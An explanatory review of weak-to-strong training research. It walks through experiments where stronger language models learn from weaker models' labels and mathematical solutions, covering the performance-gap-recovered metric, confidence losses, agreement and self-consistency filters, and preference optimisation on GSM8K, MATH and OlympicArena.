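# Weak-to-strong training in mathematical reasoning and free-form generation: what the experiments found

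## How weak-to-strong training works and how correction is measured

In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a strong language model on the outputs of a weaker one and then check whether the strong model becomes better than its teacher. The outputs can be yes-or-no labels, chess moves, worked solutions to mathematics problems or free text. Usually a small model learns from the answers of a larger and better one, a process called distillation, and is expected to improve. In weak-to-strong training, many of the teacher's outputs are wrong, and a student that copied them perfectly would be exactly as bad as the teacher.

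Interest in weak-to-strong training comes from a worry about supervising future AI systems. Developers steer language models largely by human judgement. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the highly rated ones. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied the case where they can't, such as when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. The researchers, at OpenAI, had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. This substitution also let them score the large model against correct answers they had withheld from it.

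"Strong" here refers to a model's potential. A pretrained model, which has only learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text, may have abilities that it doesn't show until further training (fine-tuning) draws them out. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, point out that a small model already tuned to follow instructions can outscore a much larger pretrained model that hasn't been tuned. The hope behind the method is that the weak data only has to draw out abilities the student already has.

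### The design of Burns and colleagues

The starting point is a dataset with known right answers, which the researchers split in half. They then go through four steps.

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on the true labels of the first half. This is the weak supervisor, and its score on a separate test set is the weak floor.
2. They let the supervisor answer the questions in the second half. Its predictions, right and wrong alike, are the weak labels.
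3. They fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. If they use all of them without any filtering, this is naive weak fine-tuning.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.

The student's score usually lands somewhere between floor and ceiling, and Burns and colleagues express its position as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

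PGR = (student's score − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, or 100%. Nothing confines the figure to that range. A student that falls below its supervisor gets a negative PGR, and Shi and colleagues report values as high as 127% in mathematics, where their student beat the model that had trained on correct solutions. (The ratio also gets noisy when floor and ceiling lie close together.)

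Burns and colleagues ran this design on three kinds of task, with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The first was language classification, which used 22 public datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to questions with two possible answers. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student trained on another 50,000 that the supervisor had answered, and the test used 5,000 more. The third was reward modelling, which used OpenAI's own comparison data for ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, and developers use it to train chat assistants.

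### What they found in 2023

The models are now old and the scores outdated, but later work still uses them as a point of reference. Students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting, though the margin varied a lot.

On language classification, naive weak fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. The paper's introduction reports a typical recovery of about half when a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) teaches GPT-4. But with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median across datasets was only about 25%.

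In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% with supervisors not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the pattern in classification. Results improved when a small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next, and so on up to the full-sized student. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. An extra round of training on the text of the replies, without the human preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR.

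These numbers may overstate how well the method works, and Burns and colleagues themselves give two reasons. The students' pretraining data probably included many of the tasks in some form, which makes the ability easier to draw out than a superhuman one would be. The students also had no particular practice at imitating small language models, whereas a future model trained on human text will be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's errors.

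PGR also ignores what the student could do before any weak training, because it measures improvement from the supervisor's score. This mattered in chess, where the models had seen games in pretraining and could already play to some extent. Some students with much weaker supervisors scored lower than the same model did with no fine-tuning. PGR can therefore be positive even when the weak data made the student worse.

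### Why PGR is a net figure

Take a test of 100 problems. The supervisor solves 40, the student solves 55 after weak training, and the ceiling model solves 70. PGR is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 50%. The scores alone don't determine which problems the student solved, so suppose someone checks them one by one:

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
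| Supervisor wrong | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The student fixed 25 of the supervisor's 60 errors, and these fixes are called student corrections. It also failed 10 problems that the supervisor had solved, so its net gain was 15. PGR is the net gain divided by the width of the gap, which is 50% here. A student that fixed 15 errors and lost no successes would have the same PGR, and so would one that fixed 45 errors and lost 30 successes. PGR alone doesn't distinguish these students, although relying on one would be very different from relying on another.

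To break down the net figure, Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. After naive weak fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which is only possible if the student copies some of the supervisor's errors. They then measured agreement separately on the questions the supervisor got right and those it got wrong. The language tasks have only two possible answers, so a student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, and the correction rate is the share of wrong labels it disagrees with. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to memorise them.

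This shortcut doesn't work for mathematics. In the table, both models get 35 problems wrong, and on those the student may have repeated the supervisor's wrong answer or given a different wrong answer. The two models could therefore agree on anywhere from 30 to 65 of the 100 problems.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain to its misfit with the weak labels, meaning how much it disagrees with them. The theory covers regression, where the model predicts a number, and the paper conjectures that a similar result, with extra terms, holds for classification. This seems right as a guide to what to encourage, but it needs care when applied to a table like the one above, because the 10 lost problems are also disagreements.

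*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares pairs of models and finds larger gains when the supervisor and student make less similar mistakes, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of that correlation comes from the accuracy gap between the models. After controlling for the gap, the correlation shrinks to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

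The same paper divides the test questions into four groups, according to whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling model each got them right, and measures the trained student on each group. Elicitation explains an important share of the gain. Another share comes from questions where the supervisor contributed something the strong model lacked, so the usual ceiling may be too low. If the ceiling model in the example solves 70 problems but misses 5 of the 40 that the supervisor solves, the two models together solve 75, so the true upper limit is higher than 70.

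### How a student can correct its teacher

Training on wrong labels can, surprisingly, produce right answers. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain this using a simple teacher that labels film reviews. It labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label if neither word appears. It makes mistakes, since a positive review of a horror film may well mention a horrible death, and it leaves many reviews unlabelled.

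A student trained on the teacher's labels can surpass the teacher in two ways. It can do better than the teacher on the reviews the teacher labelled, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction (a pseudolabel is a label produced by a rule or a model). It can also do well on reviews the teacher didn't label, which they call coverage expansion.

Both effects depend on a review's neighbours, such as its paraphrases. Some paraphrases of that warm review of the horror film contain "incredible", and the teacher labels those correctly. If the student gives similar texts similar labels, it can't learn the mistake on the original review without also getting many of the correctly labelled paraphrases wrong. Each of those errors adds to its training loss, so the student gets a lower loss by ignoring the teacher's mistake. Uncovered reviews benefit in the same way, because they too have neighbours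 with correct labels.

In this account, whether the student improves on the teacher depends largely on how the student represents the text. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the teacher exactly.

Lang and colleagues turn the argument into a bound. For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the weak labels reasonably well, it comes down to this:

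true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + e × (1 − 1.5c)

The teacher's error rate is e, and c measures how widely sets of correctly labelled examples connect to wrongly labelled ones through their neighbours. When c is 0, the bound is the sum of the two error rates. The second term is zero at c = 2/3 and negative above that, so the student's true error can be well below the teacher's.

They tested this on film reviews, using a simple classifier on top of a pretrained text representation. On negative reviews, the two-word rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4% in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The student therefore corrected the rule's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bound had indicated beforehand. On reviews with no label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and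 29% for positive ones, both better than guessing. The experiment was small and the task easy, and both the theory and the test concern classification. Shi and colleagues apply the two terms to mathematics, where it's less obvious what the neighbours of a problem are.

### The confidence loss and why it needs fixed labels

If the danger is that the student imitates errors, one remedy is to let it trust itself more. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. For a question with two possible answers, let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to the answer "yes" and f the probability that the student gives to it. The method rounds f to a firm answer h, which is 1 if f lies above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

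(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's prediction moves away from the target. This is the same as training towards a single blended target, (1 − α) × w + α × h.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Naive training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student still favours "yes". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student initially learns from the weak labels alone.

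With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with its supervisor less often, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong, which is desirable. For smaller students, however, the loss did slightly worse than naive training, and on some datasets it reduced performance.

The method relies on a short, fixed list of possible answers. Rounding f to a firm answer requires a probability for each option. The threshold also depends on balanced data. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets in advance, then set the threshold for each batch so that exactly half the examples came out as "yes". They describe this balancing as practical only with a small number of classes.

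A mathematics problem has endless possible written solutions, two correct ones may have hardly a sentence in common, and there is no known proportion of "yes" answers to aim for. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) therefore conclude in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* that the confidence loss does not naturally extend to open-ended generation. Burns and colleagues had also tried a variant of the loss that multiplies the two models' probabilities together. They thought it might suit generative tasks because it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. In preliminary tests, it helped on two language tasks but performed poorly compared with the main version.

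### From labels to written solutions

The rest of the design carries over easily. Yang and colleagues split the training set of a mathematics benchmark in half, fine-tuned the weak model on the first half with its correct solutions, and gave the strong model only the questions from the second half. The weak model now supplies a reasoning trace (the written steps) followed by a final answer.

In one example, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The weak model leaves out the doubling, adds 10 and 5, and answers 15 instead of 25. A student trained on this trace learns from a wrong method as well as a wrong answer. Naive weak fine-tuning was effective in classification but fell short on such reasoning tasks.

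Nearly all the mathematics experiments use one or both of two datasets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, GSM8K, which contains about 8,500 primary-school word problems. Each problem takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. About 7,500 are for training and 1,319 for testing.

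MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus, and within each subject they are rated from 1 (easiest for humans) to 5. In a rough comparison on 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The language models of 2021 got between 3% and 7%.

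Many later papers test on only 500 of the 5,000 test problems, a set known as MATH500. The set comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). They needed more problems on which people could mark the individual steps of solutions, so they moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and evaluated on the remaining 500, which they describe as representative of the full test set. Each MATH500 problem changes the score by 0.2 percentage points.

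### Ways of judging an output

Whether a student has corrected its supervisor depends on what counts as correct. For the two mathematics datasets, the standard measure is final-answer accuracy. MATH solutions put the final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference, treating different notations for the same value, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as equal. The check takes little compute and needs no human, but it also passes any solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues noted of their own labels in 2021.

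Process-level accuracy is stricter and counts a solution only if no step contains an error, so a person or a model has to read the steps. Lightman and colleagues paid people to do this and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They also found evidence that faulty solutions with right answers matter in practice. Small models trained to recognise correct solutions did noticeably better with labels from a large model that had learned to check steps than with labels from the final-answer check. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large model catching solutions that reach the right answer by accident. They add that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem compared with other domains.

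Pass@k, a more lenient measure, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. The same training can move a student's pass@k and its ordinary accuracy in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K for up to 100 passes through the data. Its accuracy with a single guess rose almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply, because the model had become overconfident and its guesses too alike.

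Free text usually has no final answer to check. Researchers can compare it with a reference text, for example by counting the word sequences they share, but this penalises good answers that use different words. They can also use a judge, which is a language model or reward model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. The judge makes errors too, and if it shares them with the weak supervisor, a student that copies them will appear to have improved. Reward modelling was also the setting where Burns and colleagues recovered the least of the performance gap, usually about a tenth.

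## Keeping only the answers on which two models agree

The confidence loss needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't stop a student from copying a faulty solution to a word problem. Yang and colleagues instead tried to remove the errors before training. They had the strong model solve every problem too, then applied an agreement filter, which kept the weak model's solution only if both models had reached the same final answer. In a second stage, they used the weak model's apparent mistakes as examples of what the student should avoid.

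### Models and data

The strong student was Llama2-70b, a pretrained model from Meta. Three models supervised it in separate experiments: Gemma-2b from Google, Llama2-7b from Meta and Mistral-7b from the French company Mistral AI. The number in each name is the approximate parameter count in billions. All four models date from 2023 or early 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

| | Supervisor's half (problems with solutions) | Student's half (questions only) | Test problems |
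|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1,319 |
| MATH | 6,000 | 6,000 | 500 |

GSM8K has only 7,473 training problems, so Yang and colleagues added similar problems to each half. For MATH, they tested on MATH500 and split the other 12,000 problems equally.

They retrained every parameter of the supervisors. For the student they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of added ones. The strong ceiling was 71.95% final-answer accuracy on GSM8K and 17.80% on MATH. All scores below are also final-answer accuracy.

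### Naive weak fine-tuning

Training on all the weak solutions helped very little. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the student reached 29.04% on GSM8K, against a floor of 25.17%. The same student scored 56.48% with no training when its prompt included four of Gemma-2b's solutions. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, the student reached 42.38%, against a floor of 33.81%, and with Mistral-7b it reached 61.33%, against a floor of 59.51%.

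On MATH, the student supervised by Gemma-2b scored 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%. The difference is eight questions out of 500, too few to show that the training did harm. The student supervised by Llama2-7b beat its supervisor by seven questions (5.8% against 4.4%), and the one supervised by Mistral-7b did so by four (14.4% against 13.6%). So the students usually outperformed their supervisors, as in OpenAI's 2023 experiments, but most of the gap to the ceiling remained.

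### How the filter works

The first stage has three steps.

1. The weak supervisor solves every question in the student's half.
2. The researchers pick four of those solutions at random, put them in a prompt as worked examples, and have the untrained strong model solve the same questions. Nobody checks the four examples, so some of them may be wrong.
3. A program compares the two final answers to each question and drops the question if they differ.

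Every remaining question has two solutions, one from each model. Yang and colleagues trained three versions of the student: one on the supervisor's solutions, one on the strong model's own solutions, and one on both.

Agreement is informative because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 25% of problems right and the prompted strong model independently gets 56% right, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in twenty. Both are right on 14% of the problems (0.25 × 0.56), and they share a wrong answer on less than 2% (0.75 × 0.44 × 0.05). The filter keeps about 16% of the problems, and about 89% of the answers it keeps are right.

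The real filter did about as well on GSM8K. The answers it kept were right 88% of the time with Gemma-2b, 90% with Llama2-7b and 92% with Mistral-7b. (I made up none of those three figures, but the one-in-twenty rate above is only an illustration, so the close match means little.)

The researchers also ran a second round on GSM8K. The version trained on the supervisor's solutions and the version trained on the strong model's own solutions each solved all the questions again, this time without examples in the prompt. The researchers kept the questions on which the two agreed and trained Llama2-70b afresh on the new solutions. They argue that the two versions still differ enough for their agreement to be informative, because they learned from different sources. That may be true, but both are now versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, so shared mistakes seem more likely than in the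 first round.

| GSM8K, after two rounds | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 25.17 | 33.81 | 59.51 |
| Naive weak fine-tuning | 29.04 | 42.38 | 61.33 |
| Filtered, supervisor's solutions | 45.03 | 57.47 | 66.72 |
| Filtered, strong model's own solutions | 60.12 | 63.76 | 66.64 |
| Filtered, both | 56.03 | 62.62 | 68.39 |
| Strong ceiling | 71.95 | 71.95 | 71.95 |

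The best scores were therefore 60.12%, 63.76% and 68.39%. With Gemma-2b, that's 31 points more than naive weak fine-tuning.

### How much the filter itself contributed

The 31 points come from three changes: using a different model to write the solutions, filtering them, and adding the second round. Yang and colleagues also ran experiments that separate these effects, training students on unfiltered solutions from each model, on solutions that passed the agreement filter, and on solutions selected using the true answers. The true answers would not be available in a real weak-to-strong setting, but selecting by them shows what a perfect filter on final answers would achieve.

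| GSM8K, one round | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's solutions, all | 29.04 | 42.38 | 61.33 |
| Supervisor's solutions, agreement filter | 42.91 | 53.68 | 65.96 |
| Supervisor's solutions, true answers | 46.40 | 54.21 | 67.55 |
| Strong model's own, all | 58.61 | 59.14 | 62.32 |
| Strong model's own, agreement filter | 59.21 | 61.71 | 65.43 |
| Strong model's own, true answers | 63.86 | 64.29 | 66.64 |

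The filter works very well on the supervisor's solutions. With Gemma-2b, it raises the student's score to 42.91%. Using the true answers would have raised it to 46.40%, so the filter achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement. With Llama2-7b, it achieves nearly all of it.

The best student supervised by Gemma-2b learned from the strong model's own solutions, not Gemma-2b's. Switching to the strong model's solutions, unfiltered, raises the score from 29.04% to 58.61%. The filter then adds 0.6 points and the second round another 0.9. Nearly all the gain over naive weak fine-tuning therefore comes from changing the source of the solutions, and Gemma-2b's contribution to that gain was the four examples in the prompt. With Mistral-7b, a much better supervisor, the same switch adds only about a point and the filter adds three.

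The filter does little for the strong model's own solutions when the supervisor is Gemma-2b. It can keep a correct solution only if the supervisor solved the problem too. Gemma-2b solves about a quarter of GSM8K problems and the prompted strong model solves more than half, so the filter discards most of the strong model's correct solutions, probably those to the harder problems. Selection by true answers keeps all the correct solutions, which may be why it is 4.65 points better here.

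The kept solutions also had more errors than their final answers suggest. In the experiment with Gemma-2b, GPT-4o found faulty steps in about a quarter of the kept solutions from both models.

### Why the filter weakens on MATH

Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right when both models are usually wrong. If each model in the earlier calculation gets only 12% of the problems right, both are right on 1.4% of the problems and share a wrong answer on 3.9%, so only about 27% of the kept answers are right. Real models do better than that because they tend to solve the same easy problems, but their agreement is still less reliable when their accuracy is low.

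With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, the filter kept 448 of 6,000 MATH solutions. Yang and colleagues found this too few to train on and padded the set to 1,000 with randomly chosen solutions on which the models disagreed. For Mistral-7b, they padded 584 kept solutions to 2,000. The final-answer accuracies they report, 30.40% for Gemma-2b and 24.75% for Mistral-7b, are for the padded sets, so most of the solutions in those sets were wrong.

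We can estimate how accurate the set was before padding. Gemma-2b solved 644 of the 6,000 problems. If the padding contained correct solutions at the rate expected from a random draw, about 60% of the 448 unpadded solutions were correct, or some 265. By that estimate, the filter discarded more than half of the supervisor's correct solutions and let through about 180 wrong ones. The same calculation gives a similar share for Mistral-7b. The kept solutions of Llama2-7b, which had no padding, were correct only 46% of the time.

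The scores reflect this:

| MATH, one round | Gemma-2b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Naive weak fine-tuning | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Supervisor's solutions, true answers | 15.6 | 16.6 |
| Supervisor's solutions, filter only | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| Supervisor's solutions, filter and padding | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| Strong model's own, filter only | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Strong model's own, filter and padding | 15.6 | 13.6 |
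| Both, filter only | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Both, filter and padding | 14.2 | 14.8 |

On Gemma-2b's solutions, the filter gains one point, while using the true answers gains 5.6. On Mistral-7b's solutions, the filter scores two points below naive training. Padding sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. I wouldn't read much into any single row, because with 500 questions and scores around 14%, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points.

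Too little data could do this even if the kept data were clean. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) varied the strictness of a related filter, which keeps a problem only if enough of a model's own sampled solutions end in the same answer. On MATH, raising the required share from 50% to 70% made the training data more accurate but cut it from 1,800 examples to 700. The score after training was 17.36% with the looser filter and 14.76% with the stricter one, which was hardly better than the 14.46% before training.

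The filter also depends on the range of possible answers. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested a version of it on multiple-choice questions, keeping those on which two weak teachers agreed. This beat a random selection of weak labels for students from the OLMo2 family, by two points for the largest, but did about a point worse than random selection for the three largest Qwen3 students. Two teachers choosing from a few options will often pick the same wrong one, which may explain part of this. The filter described above compares a weak model with a strong one on open-ended problems, so this is only an indirect test of it. The main mathematics comparison in *Trust Functions* has no agreement filter.

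### Learning from the supervisor's mistakes

The first stage discards every question on which the models disagree. The second stage uses those questions for preference optimisation. Each training example is a pair of solutions to the same problem, one marked as better, and training makes the better solution more probable relative to the worse one.

Without the true answers, something else has to decide which solution is better. Yang and colleagues let the student from the first stage decide by majority. They sampled ten solutions from it for each question and skipped the question unless at least six ended in the same answer. That answer then counted as correct, and the weak supervisor's solution always became one half of the pair:

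- If the supervisor had given the majority answer, its solution was the better one, and a student solution with a different answer was the worse one.
- If the supervisor had given another answer, its solution was the worse one, and a student solution with the majority answer was the better one.

In the problem about John's roommates, the supervisor had answered 15, but the student's solutions converged on 25. One solution doubled 10 and added 5, and another used x for the number of Bob's roommates and calculated 2x + 5. Either could be the better solution in a pair, with the supervisor's 10 + 5 as the worse one, and the pair would isolate the mistake of overlooking "twice".

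This stage used the student trained on both sets of solutions. It wasn't the most accurate student when the supervisor was Gemma-2b or Llama2-7b, but its solutions varied more and it was more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts. Variety matters because if a student always gives the same answer and the supervisor agrees with it, there is no worse answer to pair with it. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, the student trained only on its own solutions gave ten near-identical solutions on 37% of questions, compared with 8% for the student trained on both.

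They tried two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

−log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

where P is the probability that the student now gives to a solution, P₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the pairs count. Only the difference between the two terms matters. The student can lower its loss by making both solutions less probable, as long as the worse one drops further. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds ordinary training on the better solution, which works against that.

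| Supervisor | After stage one | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 |
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 14.2 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 14.8 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

On GSM8K, both methods helped with every supervisor. The largest gain was 8.49 points, with Gemma-2b and DPO. About half of that gain only makes up for starting from a weaker student, since the version trained on its own solutions had already reached 60.12%. With Mistral-7b, ORPO took the student past the strong ceiling by three questions out of 1,319.

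On MATH, DPO lowered every score. Afterwards, the student supervised by Gemma-2b scored the same as its supervisor, and the student supervised by Mistral-7b scored just below its own. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a regularising term in the DPO loss, which other researchers had also linked to lower scores on MATH. The majority answers must also have been much less reliable, because they came from a student that solves about one test problem in seven.

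ORPO gained 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH, or between five and eleven questions. All three changes are improvements, which is some evidence that ORPO helps, but each is small for a test of 500 problems. The researchers also tried three values of an ORPO setting and describe no separate validation set for choosing among them. They report that the ORPO students beat the strong ceiling on the two hardest levels of MATH, and take this as support for learning from incorrect solutions. I'd be cautious about that conclusion, because those two levels contain 262 of the test problems and the ceiling model solved only 89 problems across all five levels.

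### Pairs built without the weak supervisor

Even when the student's majority vote decides which answer is right, including the weak model's solution in the preference pair can help. Yang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Llama2-7b as supervisor by building pairs only from the student's own solutions. DPO on these pairs gave 62.40%, slightly below the student's starting 62.62%, whereas pairs that included the weak solution had given 66.19%. Their explanation is that self-made pairs only teach the student to prefer its frequent answers to its rare ones, which it already does.

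The explanation can't hold in general. Prasad and colleagues built all their pairs this way, from the most and least frequent answers of Llama-3 8B, a pretrained model from 2024. Over two rounds, accuracy rose from 41.17% to 63.91% on GSM8K and from 14.46% to 19.72% on MATH. Any training on majority answers would bring some of that gain, but ordinary fine-tuning on them reached only 56.71% on GSM8K, so the pairs seem to have added about seven points.

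Several differences might account for the conflict. The loss that Prasad and colleagues used includes ordinary training on the better solution, as ORPO does, and gives more weight to pairs with a lopsided vote, though removing the weighting lowered the final GSM8K score by only 1.3 points. They also had the model write new problems. Their model had not been fine-tuned on majority or agreed answers before training on the pairs, whereas the Llama2-70b student had already been through two rounds of the agreement filter and had less left to gain. The failed test supports keeping weak solutions in the pairs, but it used one supervisor, one dataset and plain DPO, and I don't think it supports doing so under other conditions.

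### Recomputing the performance gap recovered

Yang and colleagues also convert the first-stage results to PGR, using the best of the three students in each case. Their published scores are enough to redo the calculation:

| | Floor | Naive | Best of stage one | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, stage one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 60.12 | 71.95 | 8.3% | 74.7% |
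| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 63.76 | 71.95 | 22.5% | 78.5% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 68.39 | 71.95 | 14.6% | 71.4% |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 11.6 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 17.8 | −25.8% | 64.5% |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 4.4 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 17.8 | 10.4% | 71.6% |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 13.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 17.8 | 19.0% | 28.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values match the published ones. The exception is the first-stage result for Gemma-2b on GSM8K. The published figure is 75.71%, but the student gained 34.95 points across a gap of 46.78, which is 74.71%. This looks like a one-digit error and makes no substantive difference.

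The MATH rows are much less reliable than the GSM8K rows. The gap between Mistral-7b's floor and the ceiling is 4.2 points, or 21 test questions, so each question moves PGR by almost five percentage points. The 28.6% in the last row corresponds to six questions, and the −25.8% to eight. The gap for Gemma-2b on GSM8K is 617 questions.

Picking the best of three students by test score also inflates the method's PGR. With Gemma-2b on MATH, the best student has a PGR of 64.5%, but the one that went on to the second stage, trained on both sets of solutions, has a PGR of 42%. The researchers say that the differences in PGR between supervisors offer no meaningful insight, and they rely on accuracy in their main results.

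### The OlympicArena test with Llama 3

The last experiment used newer models, with Llama3-8b-instruct as the supervisor and the pretrained Llama3-70b as the student. The supervisor had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the researchers did not need to give it correct solutions. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and MATH, a few examples in the prompt were enough for Llama3-70b to do nearly as well as it could, and further training made little difference or hurt its performance.

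So Yang and colleagues took harder problems from *OlympicArena* (2024), a benchmark of reasoning problems from several disciplines that all three researchers had helped build. They used only the English problems and left out types, such as code generation, that they couldn't grade by simply comparing answers. This left 6,020 training questions without solutions and 313 test questions with known answers.

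| OlympicArena | Accuracy | Questions right, of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak floor | 11.82 | 37 |
| Naive weak fine-tuning | 12.46 | 39 |
| Filtered, supervisor's solutions, two rounds | 13.10 | 41 |
| Filtered, strong model's own solutions, two rounds | 11.50 | 36 |
| Filtered, both, two rounds | 11.82 | 37 |
| After preference stage | 15.65 | 49 |

On OlympicArena, the filter alone barely helped. In its first round it kept 746 questions, and the student trained on the supervisor's solutions to them got one more test question right than the naive student. The strong model's own solutions were worse training data than the supervisor's, presumably because the untrained Llama3-70b, prompted with weak examples, solved fewer problems than its supervisor did. On GSM8K with Gemma-2b, the strong model's solutions had been far better than the supervisor's.

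The preference stage brought the student to 15.65%, which is 3.19 points above naive weak fine-tuning, or ten more of the 313 questions. Whether chance could plausibly explain that gap depends on how many problems both students solved, which the published totals don't show. If they solved 20 problems in common, the final student solved 29 that the naive one missed, and the naive one solved 19 that the final one missed. Two equally good students would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. If the final student instead solved all 39 of the naive student's problems and ten more, chance would be a very poor explanation.

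## Keeping only the answers the weak model is confident in

The agreement filter works poorly when both models usually fail, as they did on MATH. A simpler option is to give the weak supervisor the same problem several times and trust an answer it gives repeatedly. Shi and colleagues built a two-stage method on this idea. They trained on the questions that Yang and colleagues had set aside for the student model and used the same test problems as Yang and colleagues.

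### How the two stages work

The researchers tested two pairs of models. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised the pretrained Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised the pretrained DeepSeek 67B Base. Both supervisors could already follow instructions, so the researchers didn't fine-tune them on correct solutions first.

1. The supervisor writes ten solutions to every question, with some randomness in the wording. Its most frequent final answer becomes the weak label. The share of the ten solutions that end in this answer is the self-consistency confidence.
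2. The researchers drop the questions whose confidence is below a threshold and fine-tune the strong model on the rest.
3. The trained student solves the dropped questions, again several times each. The researchers keep the ones on which the student's own confidence passes a second threshold.
4. They add these to the first set and fine-tune a fresh copy of the strong model on everything.

The supervisor therefore labels the problems it finds easy, and the student labels some of the others.

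Suppose the supervisor solves one problem 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and its wrong answers to the second are scattered. With a threshold of 70%, the first problem has an 88% chance of staying in the training set and the second has almost no chance. But the threshold also lets through wrong answers that the supervisor gives consistently. If eight out of ten of its solutions to the problem about John's roommates leave out the word "twice", the wrong answer also has an 88% chance of passing. Self-consistency can't catch this mistake, but the agreement filter could, because a second model solves the problem too.

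### Scores

All scores are final-answer accuracy, in per cent:

| | Weak floor | Naive | Best after stage one | Best after stage two | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 74.80 | 75.20 | 80.28 | 81.50 | 80.36 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
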